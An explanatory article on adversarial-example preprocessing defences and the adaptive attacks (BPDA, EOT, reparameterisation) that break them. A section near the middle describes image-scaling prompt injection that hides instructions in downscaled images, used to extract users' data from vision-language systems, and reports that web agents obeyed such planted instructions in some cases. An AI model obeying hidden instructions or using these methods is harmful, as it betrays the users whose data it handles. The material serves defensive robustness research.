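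Awasthi and colleagues kept 200 components of each colour channel in CIFAR-10, which has 1,024 pixels per channel, so the factor is at most 2.26. They found that about half that value worked well. When certified accuracy had to be at least 35% at an L2 radius of 1.0, their network had a clean accuracy of about 65%, and the best earlier smoothing method had about 50%. The earlier method was better at very small radii, because the projection discards some useful detail.

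These radii apply to the raw pixels. Awasthi and colleagues show that adding noise within the subspace after projection gives the same classifier as adding noise to the raw image and then projecting it. The second version is ordinary randomised smoothing with the projection as the network's first layer.

Awasthi and colleagues also used the R/L rule to obtain L-infinity certificates, dividing each L2 radius by the projection's gain from L-infinity to L2. Without a projection, this gain is √3,072, or about 55.4. They searched for projections that lower it and found one with a gain of at most 30.2 for CIFAR-10 and another with at most 30.0 for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. With a gain of 30.2, an L2 radius of 0.50 gives an L-infinity radius of 0.017, compared with 0.009 without a projection.

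The improvement holds only if the attacker's budget limits each coefficient of the cosine transform instead of each pixel. Awasthi and colleagues argue for such a limit because large changes to single coefficients are easy to see. Under a per-pixel limit of ε, the attacker can raise every value by ε, which produces a perturbation of length 55.4ε. A projection that keeps overall brightness preserves this whole perturbation, so its gain is again 55.4.

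### Recovery without robust classification

A linear projection offers little protection against an attacker who may change a small number of pixels (the L0 size of the perturbation) by any amount. One extreme pixel value affects many coefficients of the cosine transform, so keeping only the largest coefficients does not remove the perturbation.

Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas (2018), in *Thwarting Adversarial Examples*, proposed a non-linear preprocessor for this case. They assume that k coefficients contain most of the original image and that the attacker changes at most t of its n pixels. Given the attacked image y, the algorithm alternates between estimating the image's coefficients c and the attacker's changes e:

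c ← the k largest entries of F(y − e)

e ← the t largest entries of y − F⁻¹c

Here F is the cosine transform, F⁻¹ is its inverse, and "largest" means largest in absolute value. After enough rounds, the algorithm returns the image described by c, and a network trained on images compressed this way classifies it.

Bafna and colleagues proved that, when t is small compared with n/k, the L2 error in c is at most a constant times

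√(kt/n) · ‖the coefficients outside the top k‖.

If the original image has exactly k nonzero coefficients, the second factor is zero and recovery is perfect. The error doesn't depend on how much the attacker changed each pixel.

The proof requires k·t to be below about 0.004n. For an MNIST digit with 784 pixels, k·t can be at most 3, but the experiments used k = 40. The theorem therefore does not cover even one changed pixel in those tests, and the good recoveries there are an empirical result.

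The table shows accuracy under two L0 attacks. JSMA changed up to 30 pixels, while Carlini and Wagner's attack searched for the fewest pixel changes that would fool the network.

| Dataset and attack | No attack | Attacked | After recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, JSMA | 98.7% | 41.0% | 86.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, JSMA | 88.5% | 24.8% | 83.1% |
| MNIST, Carlini–Wagner | 99.0% | 0.0% | 72.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, Carlini–Wagner | 87.8% | 0.0% | 85.7% |

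Both attacks targeted only the network, and the recovery step ran afterwards. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes an attack on the complete system. Once the recovery algorithm has chosen which entries to keep, it is a series of linear steps, so gradients pass through those entries, although Bafna and colleagues had called their defence non-differentiable. The attackers implemented the algorithm in software that computes gradients automatically and ran Carlini and Wagner's attack unchanged on f(g(x)). The median successful attack changed 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for an undefended network.

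Bafna and colleagues did not prove that the network would classify the recovered image correctly. Suppose their theorem guarantees that the recovered image lies within a distance ρ of the compressed original. If the network also has a certified radius larger than ρ at the compressed original, it will give both images the same label. But they proved nothing about that radius, and real images are not exactly sparse, so ρ is not zero. An attacker can therefore look for pixel changes that leave only a small error after recovery but still change the label.

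Bafna and colleagues recognised this possibility. They expected only a few adversarial examples near the compressed image, and suggested starting the algorithm from random values so that an attacker could not target one. But their experiments used a fixed start, and they did not prove that harmful recoveries are rare.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* also identifies one of the original results, more than 75% accuracy on MNIST with 55 changed pixels, as a warning sign. Changing 25 pixels can be enough to change how people read a digit, so no defence is likely to be robust to 55 changed pixels.

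### Low-pass filters

A low-pass filter weakens fine patterns and keeps broad ones, but unlike a projection, it usually doesn't remove any pattern completely. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of one pixel keeps about 93% of the strength of stripes that repeat every 16 pixels, 29% for every 4 pixels, and 1% for every 2 pixels. To change the blurred image by four brightness levels, an attacker needs an amplitude of 4.3 levels for the 16-pixel stripes and about 14 for the 4-pixel stripes. For the 2-pixel stripes, the amplitude would exceed the whole brightness range.

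Such a filter helps a network whose weaknesses lie in fine patterns, but does almost nothing against broad patterns. If g(x) = Ax, the gradient of the loss with respect to the raw image is Aᵀ times the gradient at the network's input. A blur therefore weakens each pattern in the gradient by the same factor as it does in the image. Gradient descent through the filter concentrates on broad patterns from the first step, so an attacker doesn't have to work out which patterns survive.

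### JPEG compression

JPEG combines a linear transform with rounding. For a greyscale image, the encoder splits the image into 8 × 8 pixel blocks, applies the cosine transform to each, divides every coefficient by a number from a table, and rounds the result to a whole number. The decoder multiplies by the same number and reverses the transform. The number in the table is thus the step between permitted values of a coefficient. For colour images, the encoder also converts the colour coordinates and often stores colour at a lower resolution than brightness.

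The rounding steps are larger for fine patterns. In the standard brightness table at quality 50, the step is 16 for a block's average brightness and 99 for its finest pattern. Suppose an attacker can change each pixel by up to four brightness levels. Raising the whole block by four levels moves its average-brightness coefficient by 32, exactly two steps, so rounding preserves the change. The finest pattern's coefficient can move by at most 26. If it starts near zero, it stays below 49.5, half a step, and rounding erases the change.

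Bafna and colleagues liken JPEG to keeping only an image's largest coefficients. This comparison explains why JPEG removes many faint, fine perturbations, but not why it can amplify a perturbation near a rounding threshold. If the finest pattern's coefficient is 48, JPEG rounds it to 0, but if an attacker raises it to 50, JPEG rounds it to 99. Ignoring the final rounding and clipping of pixels, a raw perturbation with an L2 length of 2 becomes an effective perturbation of length 99. Rounding the coefficient causes all of this growth, since the transform's L2 gain is 1.

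JPEG compression guarantees little protection, even when an image was already saved at the same quality and its coefficients start on permitted values. The smallest rounding step in the standard table is 10, so rounding doesn't remove a shift of more than 5 in the coefficient that uses this step. Changing each pixel by a single brightness level can shift that coefficient by 7.4.

### Neural audio codecs

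A neural audio codec replaces the fixed transform and table with learned ones. An encoder network turns a sound into a series of vectors, and a quantiser replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a learned codebook. The quantiser then rounds the remaining error to an entry in a second codebook, the error left after that to an entry in a third, and so on. A decoder network rebuilds the sound from the sum of the chosen entries for each vector. Using fewer codebooks compresses the sound more and discards more detail.

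Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, tested three neural audio codecs in front of speech recognisers. The table shows the word error rate of the recogniser Whisper, which is roughly the share of words it got wrong, although added words also count as errors. The rate was 5.3% without an attack or a codec. Budgets are L-infinity limits on a waveform that runs from −1 to 1. The attack in the first column ignored the codec. The attack in the second column was BPDA with the identity function as the codec's substitute, averaged over slightly noisy inputs. Without a codec, both columns show ordinary projected gradient descent.

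| Preprocessor | Codec ignored, budget 0.001 | Codec included, budget 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 76.8% |
| MP3 | 19.6% | 59.2% |
| Opus | 19.2% | 21.9% |
| EnCodec | 10.5% | 7.1% |
| DAC | 11.1% | 7.0% |
| Mimi | 8.9% | 7.0% |

The neural codecs outperformed conventional compression at similar data rates. Under the first attack, MP3 and Opus raised the error rate of a second recogniser, wav2vec 2.0, from 10.1% to about 17%.

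The results in the second column are suspicious. An attacker who knows about the codec and has five times the budget could reuse the perturbations from the first column and do at least as much damage, but the better-informed attack did less damage against all three neural codecs. The second test used half of the recordings from the first, but a much more likely explanation than the difference in samples is that the attack failed to find effective perturbations.

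Prescott and colleagues reached the same diagnosis by tracking the attack's progress. They then replaced rounding to the nearest codebook entry, during the attack only, with a weighted average of all entries. Each entry e has a weight proportional to exp(−‖r − e‖²/τ), where r is the vector to be rounded. As τ falls towards zero, the average approaches the nearest entry. For example, if the entries are 0 and 1 and r is 0.4, the average is 0.45 at τ = 1 and 0.12 at τ = 0.1, while real rounding gives 0. Unlike real rounding, the average changes smoothly with r, so it provides a gradient that depends on the entries' positions.

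This attack caused far more errors, especially with a small or moderate number of codebooks. Against an attack that ignored the codec, a moderate number often gave the lowest error rate, because fewer codebooks damaged the speech and more preserved the perturbation. This advantage largely disappeared under the stronger attack, and adding codebooks often lowered the error rate or made little difference. Prescott and colleagues used the same schedule for lowering τ with every codec, so a better-tuned attack might do more damage.

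### The smallest perturbation that survives resizing

Shrinking an image is a linear step, g(x) = Ax, in which each row of A lists how much each raw pixel contributes to one output pixel. Many different raw perturbations can produce the same effective perturbation v. If the rows of A are linearly independent, the one with the smallest L2 length is

δ* = A⁺v = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹v.

The matrix A⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of A. Any other perturbation with the same effect equals δ* plus some change that A maps to zero. This change is perpendicular to δ*, so adding it makes the perturbation longer.

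Suppose one output pixel is 0.75 times a raw pixel a plus 0.25 times a raw pixel b, and an attacker wants to raise it by 0.10. The formula gives a change of 0.12 to a and 0.04 to b, with a length of 0.126. Changing a alone would require a change of 0.133. If a was already almost white, the attacker might not be able to raise it by 0.12, and the smallest perturbation would then be longer than the formula gives.

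The required budget of the whole system is the smallest length ‖A⁺v‖ among all v that change the network's answer. The shortest such v at the network's input may not require the smallest change to the raw image, because resizing weakens some patterns more than others.

The resizing method strongly affects the penalty. The table is for shrinking an image from 1,024 × 1,024 to 256 × 256 pixels, so each output pixel corresponds to 16 raw ones.

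| Method | Raw pixels used per output pixel | L2 length needed to change it by v |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | v |
| Bilinear, without antialiasing | 4 | 2v |
| Average of the whole area | 16 | 4v |

In L-infinity, all three methods require a change of v. Comparing the L2 figures also requires accounting for image size, because a perturbation of length 4v spread evenly over 16 pixels changes each by v, which is as visible as the same change in the small image. Nearest neighbour is unusual because the attacker can leave 15 of every 16 pixels unchanged.

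### Image-scaling attacks

An attacker can use the ignored pixels to hide another picture. *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2017) gave an early description of this attack, in which a large image that looks meaningful to a person shrinks to a chosen picture with a different meaning. In the example above, nearest-neighbour resizing reads only 6.25% of the pixels, so the attacker only needs to control those. They may change a lot, but they are scattered among unchanged pixels, so the large image can still look much like the original.

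*On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) traces these attacks to resizing methods that do not weight all pixels equally. The attacker needs to know the resizing method and the output size, but nothing about the network. Even a perfectly robust classifier would not stop the attack, because it would correctly label the resized picture, which shows something different from the original. The raw perturbation to the full-size picture may be hard to notice, but the effective perturbation after resizing is the difference between two unrelated pictures.

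Antialiasing averages over an area that grows with the amount of shrinking, so every raw pixel contributes. To make the small image show a chosen picture, the attacker would then have to change the average brightness of each area, which a person could see in the large image too. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) concludes that switching on antialiasing completely removes the attack in the form the paper studied and lowers performance by a couple of per cent. Only some of the preprocessing methods in popular machine-learning software were vulnerable by default.

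### Hidden instructions for multimodal models

Image-scaling attacks have a new use against vision-language models, which take both images and text, because the hidden picture can contain written instructions. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes images whose instructions appeared only after the system had shrunk the image. The security firm used such images to extract users' data from systems including Google's Gemini command-line tool, and reported that the attack also worked on Google Assistant, Vertex AI Studio and Genspark. SecurityWeek noted that users of a command-line tool may never see the shrunken image that the model receives.

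*Chameleon* (2025) automated the search for such images by adjusting each one based on the target model's outputs. It reported a success rate of 84.5% across a range of scaling factors, compared with 32.1% for attacks that did not adapt.

In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) described a later attack that used an image generator to embed text in finely textured scenes such as foliage or woven cloth. Shrinking the image removes much of the texture that obscures the letters but preserves their coarse shapes. The attack does not depend on a few sampled pixels, and antialiasing would probably not prevent it, since averaging preserves coarse shapes and removes fine texture.

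Zhao and colleagues counted an attack as successful if a model did not report the text at 512 × 512 pixels but reported it after the image was shrunk. They did not claim that people would overlook the text. The success rate, averaged over four commercial models and 300 images, depended heavily on the final image size.

| Size after shrinking | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 58.75% |
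| 128 × 128 | 17.68% |
| 224 × 224 | 6.85% |
| 336 × 336 | 5.60% |

The smallest size was a stress test, so the 58.75% figure does not describe typical use. Models usually did not obey the text even when they read it. When Zhao and colleagues placed the images on web pages visited by AI agents, the hidden instructions changed the agents' behaviour in only about 4% of cases.

General-purpose input transformations gave little protection. A purpose-built detector, which checks for inconsistencies between several sizes of the same image, reduced the attack success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%. When the attackers took the detector into account, it still reduced their success rate from 42.5% to 15.0%. They had only one round to adapt, so a more persistent attacker might succeed more often.

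## How preprocessing hides gradients and how attackers recover them

Gradient-based attacks on f(g(x)) depend on the chain rule. Let J be the matrix of slopes of g at x, which lists how much each output of the preprocessor changes per unit change in each raw value. The gradient that an attacker needs is then

∇ₓ Loss(f(g(x)), y) = Jᵀ · ∇_z Loss(f(z), y), evaluated at z = g(x).

The last factor, the network's gradient, is usually informative. But rounding makes J zero between bin edges and undefined at them. Multiplying the network's gradient by zero leaves the attacker with no direction to follow.

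Adversarial inputs can still exist, because the network may misclassify images in the reachable set whatever the gradients are. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* gives the extreme example of rounding an undefended network's final scores to a very fine grid. Every gradient becomes zero or undefined, but the answers hardly change, so nearly all of the network's old adversarial examples still work. One published defence accidentally did something similar by computing log(exp(y)), which mathematically equals y but makes gradients numerically unstable. Removing this operation broke the defence.

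### Three kinds of obfuscated gradient

Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that is an unavoidable result of a defence's design. They distinguish it from masking that a network learns during training, when its gradients start to point in directions that don't help an attacker.

A defence shatters gradients, leaving them missing or wrong, when it contains a non-differentiable operation, such as rounding or JPEG compression, or is numerically unstable. A differentiable operation can also shatter gradients if following them does not raise the loss over longer distances.

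Stochastic gradients arise when a defence draws new random numbers for each input. A gradient computed with one draw is the gradient of a slightly different function from the one the defended model later applies to the attacker's image.

Vanishing or exploding gradients come from long computations, such as a preprocessor that repeatedly adjusts an image until it looks natural. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes of all the passes together. If each of 100 passes halves the gradient, about 8 × 10⁻³¹ of it remains, and if each pass doubles it, it grows by a factor of about 10³⁰. (Purification with diffusion models, which denoise an image in many steps, can cause the same difficulty.)

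### BPDA: a smooth substitute on the backward pass

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the real preprocessor forwards and replaces only its slopes. Many defences try to remove a perturbation while leaving the picture recognisable, so g(x) ≈ x. The attacker can then pretend that g is the identity function, whose slope is 1:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇_z f(z), evaluated at z = g(x).

The attacker preprocesses the current image, computes the network's gradient at the result, and applies that gradient to the raw image. The general version replaces the gradient of the preprocessor g with that of any differentiable function h that is close to g. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps than usual.

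Suppose an image has two pixels with values 0.60 and 0.40, and g rounds each to the nearest multiple of 0.25. The network computes 3z₁ − 2z₂ from the rounded values z₁ and z₂, and classifies the image as "dog" if the result is at least 1.08 and "cat" otherwise. The true gradient of the whole system is zero. BPDA uses the network's own gradient, (3, −2), so the attacker raises the first pixel and lowers the second, in steps of 0.01.

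| Step | Raw pixels | Rounded pixels | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | cat |
| 1 | 0.61, 0.39 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | cat |
| 2 | 0.62, 0.38 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | cat |
| 3 | 0.63, 0.37 | 0.75, 0.25 | 1.75 | dog |

The attack succeeds at an L-infinity distance of 0.03, close to the required budget of 0.025. The score does not change for two steps, but the substitute gradient keeps moving both pixels towards an edge.

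The forward pass has to use the real rounding. An attacker who left it out would compute a score of 1.10 at step 2 and stop, although the deployed system still outputs "cat". Athalye and colleagues found that using the substitute in both passes, rather than only in the backward pass, made the attack many times less effective against thermometer encoding and completely ineffective against PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to clean up images.

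Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value x into L binary digits, so attackers need a substitute other than the identity. Athalye and colleagues replaced the jump in the jth digit with the ramp min(max(x − j/L, 0), 1), which has a slope of 1 wherever x is above the threshold j/L.

Finite differences can recover slopes without a substitute. In the two-pixel example, raising the first pixel by 0.25 gives a score of 1.25, and lowering it by 0.25 gives −0.25. Dividing the difference of 1.5 by the distance of 0.5 gives the correct slope of 3. The method runs the system twice for each input value, or about 301,000 times for one gradient of a 224 × 224 colour image with three values per pixel. Practical versions therefore estimate the gradient from a smaller number of random directions.

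BPDA requires the attacker to compute the exact forward transformation and find a useful differentiable approximation to it, as *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations* (2022) states. The defence in that paper stops attackers from computing the exact transformation by making the preprocessor depend on a secret key. Trying 100,000 random keys did not produce a useful substitute, and accuracy stayed above 75% under an attack that combined ten substitute models. These results apply only to attackers who lack the key.

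A poor substitute for a transformation's gradient can also make a defence look strong. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) tested attacks that trained small networks to imitate image transformations and used the networks' gradients. These attacks were far weaker than attacks with exact gradients, and weaker than attacks that treated every transformation as the identity. One possible reason is that the networks were trained on original images, but the attack gave them images that earlier transformations had already altered. The paper recommends that defences built from random transformations use only differentiable ones, so that they can be tested reliably.

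### EOT: averaging over random draws

Expectation over transformation (EOT) handles a random preprocessor by attacking its average behaviour. If t is a transformation drawn from a known distribution T, the attacker maximises the expected loss, using the identity

∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ f(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) · Σ ∇ f(tᵢ(x)),

where t₁ to t_k are fresh draws at every step. For example, if four draws give slopes of 3, −1, 2 and 0 for a pixel, the average is 1, and the attacker raises the pixel even though one draw pointed the other way.

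The attacker can swap the gradient and the average only if each f(t(x)) is differentiable. If a random preprocessor also rounds or compresses, the attacker combines averaging with a differentiable substitute for the preprocessor. When the substitute is the identity, the combined gradient is the average of ∇_z Loss(f(z), y) over several actual outputs z of the preprocessor. *Stochastic Security* (2020) called this combination the strongest known attack against preprocessing defences.

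EOT does not help if the attacker averages the wrong objective. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* re-examined a detector that adds random noise to an image and rejects it if the network's scores change too much. The detector's designers had little success attacking it with projected gradient descent and EOT. That attack pushes the network towards extreme confidence in a wrong class, which the detector treats as a sign of attack. The new attack instead made the scores match those of an ordinary image from another class. The detector caught only 17% of the resulting images, or 10% when it used ten sources of noise. Adding EOT to the new objective reduced detection to 0%.

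### Reparameterisation

Reparameterisation avoids differentiating through a long optimisation loop. The attacker looks for a differentiable function h whose outputs the preprocessor leaves unchanged:

x = h(z), with g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z.

For every image x = h(z), f(g(x)) equals f(h(z)), so the attacker can search over z with ordinary gradients, without differentiating g. If g replaces an image with the nearest picture that a generative model can produce, that model can serve as h.

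Athalye and colleagues attacked Defense-GAN, which replaces each MNIST digit with the nearest image its generator can produce. They found misclassified digits among the generator's outputs, close to the original images. A perfect projection would have returned these digits unchanged. Defense-GAN searches for the nearest output by gradient descent and does not always find it, so the projection altered some of the digits and undid the attack. Some of Defense-GAN's measured robustness therefore came from errors in the projection rather than from the principle behind it. A second attack, which used BPDA, succeeded on 45% of digits.

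### The ICLR 2018 case study

The methods come from Athalye and colleagues' study of nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), all of which were claimed to be robust against white-box attacks. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, and five of those seven preprocessed the input. The table gives the accuracy of the seven under the new attacks, without added adversarial training.

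| Defence | Type of obfuscation | Dataset | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations | Shattered, some also stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| Random pruning of activations | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Detection by local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
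| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 55% |

Athalye and colleagues consider the first six defences completely broken and Defense-GAN partially broken. The CIFAR-10 attacks and the attack on random resizing used an L-infinity budget of 0.031. The two remaining defences, both forms of adversarial training, did not rely on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks did not refute the claims made for them. The better of the two kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the same budget.

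In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo and colleagues tested cropping and rescaling, reducing the number of brightness levels, and JPEG compression. They also proposed two new transformations: deleting random pixels and filling the gaps smoothly, and image quilting, which rebuilds a picture from patches of clean images. The best versions kept over 60% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues later used EOT against cropping, BPDA with the identity against reduced brightness levels and JPEG, and both methods together against the two new transformations. They reduced even the strongest defence to 0% accuracy at the smallest budget Guo and colleagues had considered, and every attack produced the wrong label the attacker had chosen.

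Thermometer encoding alone appeared to keep 50% accuracy under an attack its designers had built for binary codes. BPDA reduced this to 1% at a perturbation budget of 0.015 and 0% at 0.031. Adversarial training raised the encoding's accuracy to 80%, but BPDA cut that to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The network had trained on the designers' weaker attack, so it had not learned to resist the stronger one. Chen and colleagues describe how to avoid this problem by generating the training attacks with BPDA.

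The random resizing defence shows how an attack can overfit to particular random draws. The defence scales an image to a random size, then pads it by a random amount on each side. Its designers tested it with an attack that used a small fixed set of sizes and positions, and accuracy under that attack was 32.8%. They dismissed an attack over many more as computationally impossible. Expectation over transformation (EOT), which sampled new sizes and positions at each step, reduced accuracy to 0%, even when an attack counted as successful only if the system misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

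Athalye and colleagues also reject computing time as a measure of robustness. A defence is not more robust than another just because attacking it takes ten seconds per image instead of one.

### Warning signs and their limits

Five patterns in test results suggest that a defence is masking its gradients:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones. An iterative attack should improve on a single step, so it has probably become stuck.
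- Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks, although the white-box attacker knows more.
- Attacks with no limit on the perturbation fail on some images. With enough distortion, any classifier should have 0% robust accuracy.
- Random sampling inside the norm ball finds adversarial inputs that gradient descent misses.
- Enlarging the budget does not raise the success rate.

In its designers' own tests, thermometer encoding showed a sign of hidden gradients. A black-box attack, using adversarial images made for a different network, reduced its accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack, which should have been stronger, left it at 80%.

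Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might miss some cases, but later papers treated a clean result as proof that their robustness was real. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found a counterexample in parametric noise injection, a defence that adds random noise inside the network and shows none of the five signs. On 100 ImageNet classes at a budget of 4/255, an adversarially trained network had 50.94% accuracy under projected gradient descent, and one version with noise had 60.38%. When the attack averaged its gradients over 25 draws of the noise, the noisy version's accuracy fell to 42.62%, so the noise had made the network easier to fool. They recommend adding this kind of averaging attack, known as EOT, to the checklist, but caution that even this may not reveal every case.

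The signs can also appear in defences that use no randomness. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* examined a deterministic network that keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the input switch different activations on and off, so the loss jumps between plateaus, and the gradient at any point describes only the plateau around it. Projected gradient descent seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. An attack that averaged over 20,000 random points around each image reduced accuracy from a claimed 13.1% to 0%, and from 50.0% to 0.16% for the adversarially trained version. The averaging worked by recovering the overall slope of the loss across the plateaus, since there was no randomness to remove.

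### Preprocessors that move the image far from x

Some researchers concluded that a preprocessor could defeat BPDA by breaking the assumption that g(x) ≈ x. *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure* (2019) built a random transformation from adversarial perturbations, designed so that its average output would be far from the original image. BPDA with the identity easily fooled a version whose average output stayed close to the original, and measured robustness rose as that distance increased.

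*Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2020) turned the idea into four design rules. The preprocessor should preserve the network's predictions on clean images, change the image a great deal, be random, and be non-differentiable. The large change was meant to defeat BPDA, and the non-differentiability was meant to defeat EOT. The main design compressed the image with feature distillation, a modified form of JPEG, and then randomly stretched and squeezed parts of it along a grid.

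They tested it on 100 ImageNet images, using targeted attacks with a root-mean-square limit of 0.05 per pixel. Combining BPDA and EOT produced the chosen wrong label on 7% of images and left accuracy at 58%. EOT alone could defeat either kind of random distortion they considered when it was used without the compression.

The argument is wrong because the distance between g(x) and x doesn't determine how accurate the slopes are. A preprocessor that adds 0.5 to every pixel moves the image far from x, but the identity still gives exactly the right slope. One that rounds each pixel and then inverts it also produces an image far from x. BPDA with the identity would push every pixel the wrong way, but using 1 − x as the substitute corrects the signs and restores the attack. Only the identity version of BPDA assumes that g(x) ≈ x. The general version needs some smooth function close to g. If the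 preprocessor stretches the image, an attacker who knows how it was stretched can send each pixel's gradient back to where that pixel came from.

Qiu and colleagues themselves found a stronger attack than the one behind their 7% figure. It ran EOT on the random distortion alone and checked after each round whether the image still worked after compression. Its success rate reached 50% after 59 rounds and 90% after 7,424. They called the attack impractical because 10,000 rounds took almost 20 hours, but at that pace the first 59 rounds would take about seven minutes. Compressing the image three times kept the success rate below 50% for all 10,000 rounds, but the attack still did not use gradients through the compression.

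Later evaluations weakened the general case for this approach. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* found much stronger attacks by using exact gradients for every differentiable transformation and BPDA only for the rest, which is the natural way to attack a mixture of stretching and compression. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues concluded in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* that most random preprocessors are not random enough to withstand even standard projected gradient descent. These results concern random preprocessing broadly, and the most direct evidence about Qiu and colleagues' particular design is their own search, which had a 90% success rate.

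### Thirteen more defences, and automated attacks

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* estimates that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Its own attacks on thirteen defences from leading conferences reduced the accuracy of every one substantially below the claimed figure.

The attacks needed no new techniques. Defence designers had often tested their work with an attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting it, or had left the preprocessor out of the attack. The successful attacks were usually simpler than the designers' own. They targeted the whole system, including the preprocessor, or concentrated on the component that mattered most. The thirteen defences included the sparse Fourier recovery step and ME-Net, a preprocessor that deletes random pixels and reconstructs the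 image. ME-Net met three of Qiu and colleagues' four rules, including the one about moving the image far from x.

The study left open the possibility that some versions of the underlying ideas might improve robustness. It also concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have worked against all thirteen defences.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that conclusion with language models. An agent received a defence's paper and code and had to write a program that produced adversarial images. The researchers narrowed 612,495 papers to 211 distinct defences with public code. Most of the code still would not run after a few hours of work, which left 51 implementations. They added 24 simplified defences from a self-study course on attacking such systems.

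An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded against 75% of the simplified defences and 13% of the real ones. The agent that did best on real code succeeded against 21% of the real defences and 54% of the simplified ones. Giving the models a published attack on the same defence in context did not improve results much, so they seem to have struggled to turn an idea into working code for a messy program. These figures are from March 2025, when models were much weaker than those of late 2026, but they already contradict the claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated at all. A success on the benchmark is not a definitive break, because some implementations were simplified or poorly tuned.

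Papers on new defences still report good results under adaptive attacks. *DRIFT* (2025) found that accuracy fell close to zero for JPEG compression and for a defence made of many random transformations, at a budget of 4/255. Its own method kept 60.19% accuracy on one ImageNet-style network under BPDA and EOT, and 58.73% under a version of AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. The method's designers ran these tests themselves, as the designers of the thirteen defences did, so the figures are best read as upper estimates until others have tried to break the method.

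### Tests from 2026

Gu and colleagues tested twelve preprocessing settings in their image-forwarding system: three JPEG qualities, three rounding levels, three strengths of Gaussian noise, a median filter, random resizing with padding, and rounding combined with a median filter.

Without an attack or preprocessing, the small classifier forwarded 46.3% of images to the larger one. An attack that ignored the preprocessor still raised this to 85.6% under the most effective preprocessing setting, JPEG at quality 50. When the attack included the preprocessor, using BPDA with the identity or EOT with eight draws per step, the classifier forwarded at least 99.8% of images under every setting. On clean images, preprocessing reduced the small classifier's accuracy by up to 6.1 percentage points and raised the share it forwarded by up to 7.5 points.

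Gu and colleagues allowed changes of up to 8/255, but without preprocessing a budget of 0.5/255 was already enough to make the classifier forward nearly every image. A preprocessor could therefore have raised the required budget several times over and still have failed at 8/255. The test does show that none of the twelve settings protects the system at that budget, and that the apparent benefit under the first attack arose mostly because that attack did not account for the preprocessor.

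Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARB4WM*, ran a similar comparison on world models, which are agents that learn to predict how their surroundings will change and use the predictions to choose actions. The agents controlled simulated robots from camera images, and the attacker altered the images. The researchers measured how much of the lost performance a defence restored:

recovery = (defended score − attacked score) / (clean score − attacked score).

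If an agent scores 900 normally, 300 under attack and 600 with a defence in place, the recovery is 0.5. If an adaptive attack lowers the defended score to 360, the recovery falls to 0.1. A negative value means that the agent scored lower under attack with the preprocessing than without it.

Averaged over eight tasks, JPEG compression and a median filter had the highest recovery when the attacker ignored them and the largest drop when the attacker accounted for them. Gaussian noise had a smaller drop, but only because it had helped little to begin with. A small drop under an adaptive attack is therefore evidence of a good defence only if the remaining recovery is high.

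The benefit also varied by task, and was largest when a robot arm had to slide a plate and smallest when the agent had to balance a pole on a cart. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the plate and table remain recognisable after compression or filtering, but blurring hides the thin pole, whose exact angle the agent needs to know.

### Masked gradients and certificates

Even when an attack failed because preprocessing masked the gradient, a better attack may still fail, because the network can classify every image in the reachable set correctly. For example, rounding the pixels of MNIST digits to two levels gives a gradient of zero almost everywhere, yet Chen and colleagues certified most of the test digits at a budget of 0.10.

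That system can also produce the warning signs. On some of the uncertified digits, their procedure found misclassified images within the attacker's reach, but projected gradient descent would not move towards them because the true gradients are zero. A random search might well do better. The signs would correctly show that the gradient attack was unreliable, but they would not cast doubt on the certified digits, because the proof runs the network on every rounded image the attacker can produce and never uses the gradient of g.

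## Measured attack distances with and without knowledge of the preprocessing

Preprocessing also hinders label-only attacks. Masked gradients cannot explain this, because these attacks use only a system's predicted labels, not its gradients. Sitawarin and colleagues measured how far such attacks move an image when a preprocessor is placed before the network, comparing attacks that ignored the preprocessor with attacks that took it into account.

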